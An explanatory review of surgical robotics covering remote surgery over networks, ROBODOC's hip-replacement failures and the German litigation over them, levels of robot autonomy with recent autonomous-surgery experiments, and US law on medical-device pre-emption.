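|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch nine holes in order, one hand | 18.8 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Pass a rope between two hands | 39.6 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Move sticks to new holes, one hand | 27.2 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 42.3 |
| Pass rings from hand to hand | 40.7 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |

A delay of 150 milliseconds made the rope task 36% slower and the stick task 56% slower. Errors rose more gradually at first, then steeply between 200 and 300 milliseconds, perhaps because people had been slowing down to stay accurate.

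Nankaku and colleagues concluded that a delay of up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable, and the Japanese guidelines set the same limit for network and video coding delays combined. But performance did not change suddenly at 100 milliseconds. Even 70 milliseconds slowed participants significantly, and every task took slightly longer at 100 than at 70. A better argument for the limit is that experienced robotic surgeons with a 100-millisecond delay were about as fast as beginners without one. However, only five participants were experienced, and everyone faced the delays in increasing order, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. The delays were also constant, which a real network cannot guarantee.

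Experiments with still targets had suggested limits on delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds. Pazzaglia and colleagues cite advice that a delay of less than 10 milliseconds is best for controlling bleeding, up to 100 is acceptable for accurate movement, and anything under 200 is still safe. Their own operation had a delay of about 20 milliseconds, which would not meet the target for controlling bleeding. An American surgical society accepts a delay of 450 milliseconds for spoken advice.

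### The randomised trial

The best clinical evidence is a trial in five Chinese hospitals. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 patients to a remote or a local surgeon, all using the Edge MP1000 robot. Forty needed their prostate removed and 32 needed part of a kidney removed. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, and every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations.

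An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to large blood vessels or nearby organs, and did not have to be postponed because of a fault or switched to another method. Handing over from the remote surgeon to the local one counted as a failure. Nine patients withdrew, mostly because they lacked confidence in the Chinese robot or in remote surgery. Among the rest, all 32 remote operations and 30 of the 31 local ones succeeded. The one failure occurred because equipment had crushed a cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia.

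Wang and colleagues decided in advance to call remote surgery "non-inferior" if its success rate was at most 10 percentage points lower than that of local surgery. After filling in the missing results statistically, they estimated that the rate was 2 points higher, with a plausible range from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. Blood loss, time in hospital and early recovery were similar. The median operation took 151.5 minutes remotely and 135 locally, a difference that could be due to chance. One patient in the remote group had a heart attack, which the researchers did not attribute to the surgery.

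A margin of 10 percentage points seems generous, since it would allow one extra failure in every ten operations, but it is more reasonable given that most failures would mean a change of console and not an injury. Still, 32 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The surgical teams judged success themselves and knew which patients had a remote surgeon, though they followed written criteria and kept video. At least one author was affiliated with the robot's manufacturer. Follow-up lasted six weeks, which is too short to show whether the cancer returned.

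The trial supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, on good dedicated lines, an expert can do these two operations from far away about as reliably as from the same room. It did not compare a distant expert with the less experienced surgeon a rural patient might otherwise have.

Other studies are weaker. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* describes a trial of 18 patients with no comparison group, and most other reports describe a few successes. Hospitals may be less eager to publish failures.

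### When the connection fails

The network provider in 2001 promised that its line would work 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of failure a year. Wang and colleagues describe the switch to a local surgeon as rapid but don't say how long it takes, so the times in this table are rough estimates for a robot with a second console beside the patient.

| Time after the link fails | Robot | People |
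|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Stops receiving commands and holds its instruments still | The remote surgeon's picture freezes |
| 1 to 5 seconds | Switches to a backup line, if it has one | The remote surgeon reports the fault on a separate voice line; the bedside surgeon checks the local picture for bleeding |
| 5 to 30 seconds | Passes control to the second console | The bedside surgeon sits down, checks where each instrument is and takes over |
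| After that | Follows the bedside surgeon's hands | The bedside surgeon continues, or waits if the link is likely to return |
| Minutes, if the robot itself has failed | Stays still | The team removes the robot and finishes by hand |

Zeus had a mode that kept both halves of the system switched on but inactive during a network fault. Holding still is usually the safest fallback, although an instrument pulling on tissue when the link fails may keep pulling.

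*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports five operations between two hospitals 5 kilometres apart. Near the end of the first, a prostate removal in São Paulo in early 2026, a cable came loose at the patient's side. The bedside surgeon took over for the last ten minutes or so, and the patient went home the next day. The long-distance connection worked throughout, so a backup line would not have helped, nor would it have prevented the one failure in the Chinese trial. In both studies the failure came from a cable near the robot, which a hospital can check before an operation far more easily than it can check a national network.

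Losing the connection to the remote surgeon ten minutes before the end of an operation is less dangerous than losing it midway. In the Chinese trial, surgeons removing part of a kidney usually clamped its artery, typically for only 16 to 20 minutes, because a kidney without blood is soon damaged. If the link fails with the artery clamped and the tumour half out, the bedside surgeon has to finish cutting, sew up the kidney and release the clamp within minutes. That takes skill with the robot and with this operation, and the ability to switch to open surgery if the robot has failed too. The bedside surgeon must also have followed the operation closely enough to know what the remote surgeon was about to do. That may be difficult after two hours of only watching, as it was for people in the simulation trials of automation.

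Someone also has to decide when the connection is too poor to continue. In São Paulo, the remote surgeon judged this without a numerical limit. The Japanese guidelines give the decision to the local team and require written criteria, which the team in Newcastle lacked. The remote surgeon notices a delay first, but the local team can see the patient and must deal with the consequences, so it makes sense to let either side stop the operation.

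### Who is responsible for what

Under the Japanese guidelines for telesurgical support, the main duties divide up as follows:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Remote surgeon | Qualify as an instructor on the robot in use; train in remote surgery; plan the case with the local surgeon |
| Local surgeon | Treat the patient; be able to finish the operation; stop the remote work if it becomes unsafe |
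| Both hospitals | Approve the arrangement; test the connection; protect it from intruders; agree in writing how to share responsibility |
| Network provider | Help to keep the line secure; ideally, be reachable urgently during surgery |
| Manufacturer | State the bandwidth the robot needs; make it cope with delays and lost data; have someone on call |

The local surgeon and the head of the local hospital answer for the outcome in principle, unless the written agreement shares responsibility with the remote side. This gives the patient someone nearby to hold to account, but it seems harsh on the local surgeon, who may be less experienced than the remote surgeon and cannot stop a wrong cut that takes a fraction of a second. The local surgeon can fairly answer for choosing the patient, preparing the team and taking over in time, but the remote surgeon seems the better person to answer for the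 cut.

The guidelines help settle such disputes by requiring the robot to record every change of control. A full investigation would also need a record of the delay. If the picture was 400 milliseconds late when the remote surgeon cut an artery, the network provider might be to blame, or the surgeon might be, for continuing despite a visible delay. The researchers in São Paulo noted only one representative delay for each operation, which would not be enough to determine who was at fault.

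### Consent and borders

In São Paulo, patients signed a separate form for remote surgery. It described the procedure as experimental and stated how far away the surgeon would be and which failures would lead the bedside surgeon to take over. Patients could refuse and still have conventional surgery. The team told them the surgeons' names and qualifications in person but left these off the form. The Japanese guidelines add that patients should know who will receive their medical data, and recommend a video call with the remote surgeon beforehand.

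*A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery*, a 2026 review, found four relevant guidance documents from professional societies. All four assume a local surgeon is present, so none helps a hospital explain full telesurgery to a patient.

Licensing is harder to settle because a medical licence normally covers one country, state or province. A surgeon who operates across a border may need permission to practise where the patient is as well as at home, as the proctors in Newcastle did. The FDA's exemption for the Angolan operation covered testing the robot and would not by itself license an American surgeon to operate on a patient in Angola.

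The patient, the surgeon and the robot's maker may be in three different countries, as they were for the operation in Gibraltar, which used a robot from a company in Shanghai. If something went wrong, the patient would have to find out which courts could hear the case and whose law applied. In 2002, Marescaux and colleagues called for an international committee to write common rules. Pazzaglia and colleagues report that each cross-border operation still needs its own agreement. The agenda for the Society of Robotic Surgery's July meeting, *Medical Device Regulation* (2026), includes cross-border liability.

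### Access for patients far from a specialist

*Opportunities and Barriers to Rural Telerobotic Surgical Health Care in 2021* points out that most rural communities lack specialist surgeons. Patients may have to travel far for an operation, and a remote surgeon could spare them the journey. The benefit could be much greater in an emergency, when the patient cannot travel, provided the local hospital already has a suitable robot, a tested network connection and staff who know how to use them.

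Pazzaglia and colleagues object that requiring the local hospital to have a surgeon who can do the whole operation alone "defeats the core purpose of telesurgery", because the patient would then hardly need a remote one. They expect that local teams will eventually need only to manage complications. On present evidence that would be a large step, because a team that can stop bleeding may still be unable to finish removing a tumour.

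The objection is weaker if the local surgeon is competent but not expert. Japan requires a qualified local surgeon who has done the planned operation before or has had direct instruction in it at least once. Such a surgeon could finish the operation adequately in an emergency. Normally, the patient would benefit from the expert's greater skill, and the local surgeon would learn from working with the expert. This arrangement can improve care at a hospital that already has surgeons but does little for one that has none.

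Many remote operations so far have connected places with little need for remote surgery. The distance was 5 kilometres in São Paulo and 20 in Belgium. *From Concept to Clinical Practice* (Rajappa, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2025) describes a hernia repair in India in which the patient was in Chennai, one of the country's largest cities, and the surgeon was in the smaller city of Salem. These were sensible places to test a new method because experts were nearby. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a robot and a dedicated line for patients in a remote area needs to compare a distant expert with the surgeon it already has and with the cost of sending patients to the city.

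## Surgical robots that cut without the surgeon's hand

In remote surgery, the instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements at any distance, but ROBODOC, a robot for hip replacement, cut by itself. A surgeon approved a plan, started the machine and watched as it milled a cavity in the patient's thigh bone. Caetano da Rosa (2008), in *Operationsroboter*, counts about 10,000 such operations in Germany between 1994 and 2004.

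In a hip replacement, the surgeon removes the worn head of the thigh bone and fits a metal stem into the shaft below it. Without cement, the bone has to grow onto the stem, so the fit should be tight. Surgeons traditionally shape the cavity by hammering in toothed files of increasing size, which can leave gaps and sometimes splits the bone. Starting in the mid-1980s, the engineer Russell Taylor and his team adapted an industrial robot arm to mill the cavity instead. They hoped a closer fit would make implants last longer.

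### Planning, registration and milling

Before the operation, a surgeon put two metal pins into the thigh bone, and the patient had a CT scan. At a workstation, the surgeon picked a stem from a library of implants and placed its image inside the three-dimensional picture of the bone. The software then calculated the shape of the cavity for the stem.

The plan gave the cavity's position in the scan, but the robot needed its position in the operating room. Working out one from the other is called *registration*. Staff clamped the leg so that the bone could not move, and the robot measured where the pins were. If **p** is a pin's position in the scan and **q** its position in the room, the software looks for a rotation R and a shift **t** that satisfy

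**q** = R**p** + **t**

for every pin. Three pins that do not lie in a line are enough to determine both, and ROBODOC's first American trial used three. Two points alone would leave the bone free to turn about the line between them, so a two-pin system needs a further measurement, such as the direction of a pin.

If the rotation calculated during registration is wrong by half a degree, a point 150 millimetres from the centre of rotation ends up 150 × tan 0.5° = 1.3 millimetres out of place, and the robot would mill a correctly shaped cavity in slightly the wrong position. In a later version without pins, the surgeon touched points on the bone with a probe, and the software found the position in which those points best matched the bone's surface in the scan.

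Milling took about 20 minutes. The surgeon held a control with a stop button, and the robot also stopped by itself if the cutter met too much resistance. Innolitics, a company that catalogues FDA clearances, lists a bone movement monitor as a feature of a later version. If the bone moves, the registration is no longer valid, and the team has to repeat it before the robot can continue. When the cavity was finished, the surgeon drove in the stem, put the joint back together and closed the wound.

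Unlike a da Vinci, ROBODOC kept cutting even if the surgeon stayed still. The surgeon could interrupt it but not steer it. Its automatic stops protected the bone from misplaced cuts but did not monitor the muscles that staff had pulled aside to make room for the cutter.

### The randomised trial

In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (2003), Honl, Dierk and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to surgery with ROBODOC or by hand. The system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations, and the surgeons finished those by hand. The table compares the other 61 with the 80 manual operations. Its last row excludes two manual patients because they needed a second operation for an infection.

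| Outcome | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average angle between stem and bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients whose new hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Second operations for repeated dislocation or a marked limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot placed the stem more accurately, as its designers had intended. Patients in the robotic group also scored better on some measures of hip function during the first year, but by two years the groups were equal. Dislocations occurred in 18% of the robotic group, compared with 4% of the manual group. Leaving out the 13 failed attempts could distort this comparison, because those patients may have differed from the rest. But even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 would be about 15%, still about four times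 the manual rate.

In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage had caused the extra dislocations. That is plausible, but they could inspect the tendon only in the patients who did worst.

Other studies were more favorable to the robot. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* notes that the rigid leg holder might harm the same muscles, but found no significant difference in hip movement between 25 robotic and 25 manual patients six months after surgery. The high dislocation rate may therefore be partly due to how surgeons in the trial that reported it exposed the hip for the robot, although a comparison of only 50 patients could easily miss a moderate difference. The robot also seems to reduce the risk of breaking the thigh bone during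 surgery. A later review, *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, cites a trial in which five thigh bones broke during manual filing.

Either way, the cutter seems to have followed its plan. The plan described only the bone, and the worst injuries were to soft tissue.

### How Germany stopped using ROBODOC

The FDA had not allowed the robot's American maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, to sell it in the United States. An accident hospital in Frankfurt bought one in May 1994, and a German inspection company certified it that year. According to Caetano da Rosa, the main criterion was safety, and nobody had shown that the robot helped patients. Newspapers compared it to a Rolls-Royce. The hospital stated on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot. German hospitals soon had about 60 machines, including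 those of a German rival, CASPAR.

Erna-Maria Götz chose ROBODOC in 1997 after seeing it on television. The operation left her with wasted muscles and a permanent limp, and cut her ability to walk by 80%. Her surgeon refused to discuss it with her. In January 2003 she founded a patients' group, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* published a critical article the same month. A health insurer then commissioned an assessment, which called the method experimental in April 2004. The German device regulator published criticism in May, and hospitals shut the robots down. The doctor who had introduced ROBODOC in Frankfurt later said that without the patients' protests it might still be running.

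The insurers' medical service also examined 44 complaints. *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc®* (2005) reports that they covered the whole range of complications of hip replacement, such as nerve damage and dislocation, but none specific to the robot. The robot could still have made these complications more common. In the trial by Honl and colleagues, two or three of the 61 robotic patients would have had a dislocation at the rate seen with manual surgery, but eleven did. The robotic method therefore probably accounted for eight or nine dislocations, but examining individual patients could not show which ones. The insurers' doctors concluded that they had to judge each complaint separately, as courts do with lawsuits.

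In December 2004, German patients sued the robot's maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, in California, claiming that the robot was defective. The company denied this. It also told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2004) that its liability insurance had ended in June because it could not pay the premiums, and that it might not be able to afford a defence. *Surgical Robots*, an article from AORN, an American association of operating-room nurses, reports that a judge dismissed the case because it belonged in Germany, and that the company then suspended operations. Even if the patients had won, they might have received very little. In Germany, nearly 200 proceedings were under way by 2008, and some patients had received five-figure settlements.

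### The 2006 ruling on consent

The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on one of the German cases in *Urteil VI ZR 323/04* (2006). In September 1995, a surgeon had used ROBODOC to give a woman a new hip. The operation took five and a half hours. The implant fitted exactly, but the operation damaged a nerve, and she lost some use of her leg and foot.

The court found no error in the treatment. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed its expected benefits against its known and suspected drawbacks, and the patient had not shown that her doctors had failed to do this. An expert testified that an operation with the robot could well take as long as hers did. The surgeon also had to rebuild part of the hip socket, expose the nerve and cut through almost 15 centimetres of fat.

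The court was stricter on consent. The doctors had to tell her that she could choose between an established operation and a new one, and they had done so. But when a method is new and its risks are still unsettled, doctors must also tell patients unmistakably that it may carry risks nobody knows about yet, and her doctors had not done this.

She still lost. She had suffered nerve damage, a risk the doctors had warned her about when they explained the conventional operation. The court reasoned that a patient who has knowingly accepted a risk cannot claim compensation if it occurs, even if the doctors did not disclose other risks.

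One objection is that a patient told about unknown risks might have chosen the operation by hand and kept a healthy nerve. The court's answer works only if the risk of nerve damage was the same with both methods, or if nobody could have known that it was not. The judges pointed out that the study showing more nerve damage with ROBODOC dated from 2003, eight years after her operation, which is a good reason not to blame the doctors for failing to mention it. But she was then harmed by a danger that was unknown in 1995, and the doctors should have warned her that such dangers might exist. A patient with an injury that no doctor had mentioned, such as a torn tendon, might have had a better case.

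The rule still applies, although the robot is no longer in use. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) describes a later case in which the same court treated a plastic spinal disc, implanted in 2011, as a new method even though the disc had European certification.

### TSolution One and robots that guard a boundary

Curexo bought the ROBODOC technology in 2007, according to The Gray Sheet's *Curexo’s DigiMatch Robodoc*, and the FDA cleared the pinless version for hip replacement in August 2008. Curexo's American business later renamed itself Think Surgical. Its robot, TSolution One, received its first clearance in 2015 and divides the work much as ROBODOC does. The software prepares a plan for each patient, the surgeon finalizes it, and the arm mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutter and a screen.

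For ROBODOC's 510(k) clearance in 2008, its maker named three existing robots as equivalents, including the da Vinci. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) compares the robots' scans, plans, registration and arms, but not who moves the tool. It describes ROBODOC as working "under direct control by the surgeon", which is true only in the sense that the surgeon approves the plan and can stop the robot.

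With another of the three, the Tactile Guidance System, the surgeon instead moves by hand a cutting tool attached to a robot arm. Innolitics describes a version for the hip socket in which the software sets boundaries in space and the arm keeps the tool within them. The arm gives way easily inside these boundaries, but its motors push back when the tool reaches the edge.

Such a wall is never completely rigid. Suppose the arm pushes back with 20 newtons for every millimetre the tool goes past the boundary. A surgeon who pushes against it with 40 newtons, about the weight of a four-kilogram bag, cuts two millimetres too far. Designers can make the wall stiffer or have the cutter switch off when it crosses the boundary.

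| | Robot that mills by itself | Robot that guards a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves the cutter | The robot, along a planned path | The surgeon |
| If the surgeon does nothing | The robot keeps cutting | The cutter stays where it is |
| If the registration is wrong | The cavity is in the wrong place | The boundary is in the wrong place |
| Bone left behind by mistake | Unlikely, if the plan is right | Possible, because the boundary only limits cutting |
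| Muscle in the cutter's way | The surgeon has to notice and stop the robot | The surgeon can steer round it |

Surgeons now mostly use boundary robots for hips, and these do not seem to have ROBODOC's problem with dislocation. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, an October 2026 review, gives the most weight to a study of more than 16,000 matched patients. Hospitals readmitted 0.09% of robotic patients for a dislocation, compared with 0.39% of the others, or three fewer in every thousand. The study did not assign patients at random, so the surgeons or hospitals that use robots may explain part of the difference. *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, from August 2026, concludes that robots do not significantly reduce dislocation. *Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Hip Arthroplasty* points out that some of the research behind such conclusions mixes old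 and new machines. Overall, the newer robots seem no worse than surgery by hand at avoiding dislocation, and may be slightly better.

### How many robots act by themselves

Lee and colleagues searched FDA databases up to December 2023 to find out how independent surgical robots had become. They identified 49 robots from 37,981 records and rated each robot's independence on their scale.

| Level | Robots | Share | With clinical data |
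|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the surgeon controls every movement | 42 | 86% | 13 |
| 2: the robot performs a set task | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3: the robot proposes a plan and carries it out after approval | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | – |

The three robots at level 3 are one that positions the needle for prostate biopsies, one that harvests hair follicles for transplants, and TSolution One. Only 19 of the 49 robots (39%) came with data from tests on patients. The more independent robots had such data more often, which is partly reassuring. ROBODOC had clinical data too, but its two American trials mainly measured the position of the stem and general hip function, and the maker's summary of them does not mention dislocation.

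There seems to be no later count on the same scale. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) still uses the count of 49. That number is now too low, because the FDA has cleared more robots since the count was made, including da Vinci 5.

The percentages also depend on a few difficult judgements. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, following limits the surgeon draws on an ultrasound image. Lee and colleagues put it at level 2 because it performs a set task, but Khanna and colleagues put it at level 3 because it carries out a plan made for the particular patient. Moving this one robot would swap the percentages for levels 2 and 3.

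By contrast, *Surgery 4.0*, published in August 2026, puts both bone-milling robots and laser eye surgery at level 4. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and attaches the laser to the eye, and the machine then cuts a flap and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. The review even describes pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as level 5 in all but name.

The two papers agree on what these machines do but differ on which part of the work should determine the level of autonomy. *Surgery 4.0* mostly considers execution and counts an action as highly autonomous if a machine changes the tissue while the surgeon only supervises. Lee and colleagues also consider where the plan came from. Under their definitions, an eye laser that follows the surgeon's settings would probably be at level 2, because the surgeon has specified the action in advance. *Surgery 4.0* itself notes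 that this autonomy is programmed, not learned.

*Surgery 4.0* is more useful for a patient who wants to know whether a hand or a machine will make the cut, while the scale used by Lee and colleagues is better for finding out who chose the cut. Their percentages count robot models rather than operations. If they counted operations, autonomous cutting would account for far more than 6%, because laser eye surgery is so common.

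### Soft tissue and the STAR robot

Lasers and milling robots work on parts of the body that staff can hold still and that keep their shape. Bowel stretches, slides and moves with every breath, so a plan made from a scan is soon out of date. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the first well-known attempt to deal with this in a living animal. It had to sew two cut ends of bowel together. The stitches must be evenly spaced and equally tight, because a leak can kill the patient.

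In the latest version, one arm holds a suturing tool and another holds the cameras. People first place markers, which are visible in near-infrared light, on the bowel. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, uses the markers and the camera images to track the tissue. The software then generates several stitching plans, and the surgeon picks one and can change it. The robot times its movements to the animal's breathing and uses a force sensor to detect when the thread is tight enough.

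Shademan and colleagues published the first tests on living pigs in 2016. Surgeons opened the abdomens of four pigs, and STAR sewed the bowel. People adjusted roughly two stitches in five. In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues reported keyhole operations on four more pigs, which they followed for a week afterward. About a third of the stitches still needed correcting. The results were comparable with those of surgeons working by hand, and the stitches were more consistent.

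These corrections matter in judging how independent STAR was, because a person watched each stitch and could adjust the needle before it did harm. The experiments show that a robot can do most of this job well under close supervision, but not how the bowel would have healed if nobody had intervened.

### SRT-H and learning by imitation

In STAR, the neural network found the tissue, but engineers programmed the robot's movements. SRT-H, which Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described in 2025, learned its movements too. The researchers recorded people using a da Vinci research robot to operate on gallbladders from dead pigs, and trained the software to imitate them.

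The system has two parts. The upper part processes the camera images and issues a short instruction in ordinary language, such as an order to place the next clip on the duct. The lower part uses the instruction and the images to move the instruments. If an instrument misses its target, the upper part can issue a correction, such as moving the arm left. Training included examples of recovering from mistakes, so that one poor movement need not ruin the rest of the operation.

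Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It had to put three clips on the duct and three on the artery, then cut both, a sequence of 17 tasks. It completed the sequence on all eight without a person correcting its movements, though it corrected itself several times. It was slower than an expert surgeon.

People had exposed the two tubes beforehand, which is a difficult and dangerous part of the real operation. A person also had to reload the clips. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

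Khanna and colleagues doubt that AI can replace a surgeon's judgement, because much of what surgeons know is *tacit*, meaning they learn it by practice and cannot put it into words. This is a serious problem for a robot that follows written rules, but less so for a system like SRT-H, which learns from recordings of what surgeons do. Such a system can learn by imitation only what the recordings contain, though, and they may not include a rare bleed or an unusual artery, when an experienced surgeon's judgement matters most.

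### Results from 2026

Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, had a robot cut tumours out of artificial kidneys. They made the kidneys from a water-based gel, in shapes copied from four patients' scans. The robot was meant to leave a 6-millimetre layer of healthy tissue around each tumour. This is hard because the tumour disappears from view as the robot cuts underneath it.

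A camera measures the visible surface, and a neural network estimates where the tumour and the rest of the kidney lie beneath it. The researchers trained the network entirely on computer simulations of cut and deformed kidneys. One arm lifts the tumour with a suction cup while another cuts with an electric current. The robot takes new pictures and makes new plans as it cuts, and a person must approve each plan before the cutting arm moves.

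The robot made 77 cuts and removed all eight tumours without cutting into any of them. In four further operations, it took only one picture at the start and assumed that the tumour kept its shape. All four failed, evidently because the robot did not keep measuring. It punctured three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth operation.

During the eight successful operations, the supervisor asked the robot for a new plan 20 times, or about once for every four cuts. The suction cup lost its grip three times. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would have cut into a tumour, so the supervisor may share credit with the robot for the perfect score.

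A kidney surgeon also removed four of these tumours, all successfully:

| Average per operation | Robot with supervisor | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 minutes | 3 minutes 46 seconds |
| Thinnest layer of tissue left around the tumour | 2.2 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Kidney tissue removed with it | 11.6 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |

The robot cut further from the tumour but removed more than twice as much kidney. This is partly because the robot was told to aim for a 6-millimetre margin, while the surgeon used whatever margin seemed right. The extra eight minutes could matter in a patient whose kidney artery is clamped.

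In real operations of this kind, surgeons leave some tumour behind in about 5.5% of cases. Each operation takes nearly ten cuts, so a robot would have to fail on fewer than about 0.6% of cuts to do as well, and 77 cuts are too few to show that it can. Kilmer and colleagues add that a cut into a tumour often goes unnoticed until a laboratory examines the tissue hours or days later. A supervisor may not notice such an error in time to stop it, so the check has to come before the cut, as it did here.

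In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took an existing model that handles pictures and text and trained it further on recordings of 21 knee replacements that surgeons had performed with a commercial robot. The model uses the patient's scans, live pictures and the tracked positions of the bones to write simple commands to move, align or cut. A filter blocks commands that break certain rules, such as a command to cut before the blade is properly aligned.

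In seven trials on an artificial knee, the system's success rate averaged 86% across the six standard cuts. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a patient, and older robots can already mill bone accurately to a fixed plan. A learned system might be better at adapting when something changes during the operation, but a test on a rigid model without muscles or blood provides little evidence of this.

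### Learned systems and living patients

Some robots in clinical use contain software trained on examples. Lee and colleagues found two whose makers had told the FDA about such features, and three more whose makers mentioned them only in their marketing. One of those three was the hair-transplant robot, whose maker advertises that machine learning helps it recognise and map follicles. Another of the five, Senhance, uses machine learning to help control the camera while the surgeon operates.

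No robot that learned its cutting or stitching movements by imitation, as SRT-H did, appears to have operated on a living patient. Kilmer and colleagues describe autonomous surgery as still largely confined to academic research, and they have not yet tested their own robot on bleeding tissue. STAR has sewn living tissue, but only in animals and mostly with programmed movements. In *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, Wang, Bai and Ren (2026) propose partial autonomy, in which AI carries out small steps, such as holding tissue taut, while the surgeon chooses the task and can take over at any moment. They have not yet tested this proposal.

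Khanna and colleagues argue that developers should first ask whether an autonomous robot meets a clinical need. ROBODOC would have done badly on that test, because hip replacement by hand was already reliable. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, suggest a more promising use, removing blood clots from the brain after a stroke. These patients lose brain tissue while they wait for treatment, and many live far from a hospital with the right specialist. The blood vessels also limit where a catheter can go, which makes the task simpler than cutting through soft tissue. Yang, Kang and their co-authors would automate only the hardest part, steering the catheter up into the brain. Local staff would insert it, and a specialist elsewhere would approve the plan and supervise.

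## Who answers in law: device approval and liability

An American patient injured by a medical device normally sues under state law, but federal law can block the claim. Whether this *pre-emption* applies depends largely on how the device reached the market. A pacemaker has premarket approval, the stricter route, so most lawsuits over its design fail. The maker of a surgical robot with 510(k) clearance has much less protection.

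The rule comes from the Medical Device Amendments, a 1976 federal law that bars states from setting device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a jury's verdict counts as a state requirement, and whether the FDA had set any requirement that the verdict could contradict.

### Lohr and Riegel

Lora Lohr received a Medtronic pacemaker in 1987. It failed three years later, apparently because of a defective lead, and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the lead through the 510(k) process, finding only that it was equivalent to one sold before 1976, which no regulator had reviewed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), all nine justices agreed that she could sue over the lead's design. The FDA had never required a particular design, so a verdict against this one would not conflict with any federal requirement. Five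 justices also allowed her claims about manufacturing and warnings. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) application, compared with 1,200 on one for premarket approval.

Charles Riegel's case involved a balloon catheter that did have premarket approval. In 1996 his doctor used it to open a blocked heart artery, although the label advised against using it in arteries like his. The doctor also inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of 8. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed life support and an emergency bypass. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled against him eight to one.

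Justice Scalia wrote that premarket approval sets federal requirements for the specific device, because the maker may not change its design, manufacture or label in ways that affect safety without the FDA's permission. He reasoned that a verdict that the catheter should have been safer would add a state requirement to the federal ones. He also argued that a jury sees only the patient a device harmed, while the FDA has to weigh that harm against the benefit to other patients.

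Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients after earlier devices had injured thousands of people. She found it hard to believe that Congress meant to remove their main means of compensation without saying so. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2008 and 2009 to reverse the ruling, but none passed.

Scalia's argument is most convincing when the FDA has weighed the risk that caused the injury. It is weaker for a fault that appeared years after approval, like the one in the Accolade pacemaker batteries, but the ruling covers both kinds of case.

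### Claims that survive

*Riegel* still allows *parallel claims*, in which the state-law duty matches a federal one. If a maker departs from the specifications the FDA approved, a patient can sue over the departure, because state law then requires nothing beyond what federal law already does.

Suppose an Accolade pacemaker enters Safety Mode, muscle signals stop the pacing, and the patient faints and breaks a hip. A claim that Safety Mode should have sensed between two electrodes at the end of the lead, as other designs can, would probably fail because the FDA approved the pacemaker with its existing Safety Mode. A claim about the battery has better prospects, because the fault came from how factory workers made it. If the approved manufacturing process did not allow their technique, the claim is parallel and can go ahead. If it did, the claim fails, as Riegel's did.

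*Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), a case about bone screws, adds a second limit. The Court held that patients cannot sue a company for deceiving the FDA, because only the federal government can enforce the duty to be honest with the agency. Prosecutors could charge Guidant with making a false statement to the FDA, but a patient could not have sued over that statement. A patient with an approved device must therefore show that the company's conduct broke a federal rule and would have been wrong under state law even without that rule.

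| Claim | Pacemaker with premarket approval | Surgical robot with 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| The design was unsafe | Barred | Allowed |
| The FDA-approved warnings were too weak | Usually barred | Allowed; the FDA has not approved the warnings in the same way |
| The device departed from its specifications | Allowed | Allowed |
| The company did not report injuries to the FDA | Allowed by some courts, rejected by others | Disputed too, but the patient can sue over warnings to doctors instead |
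| The company deceived the FDA | Barred | Barred |
| The doctor or hospital was careless | Allowed | Allowed |

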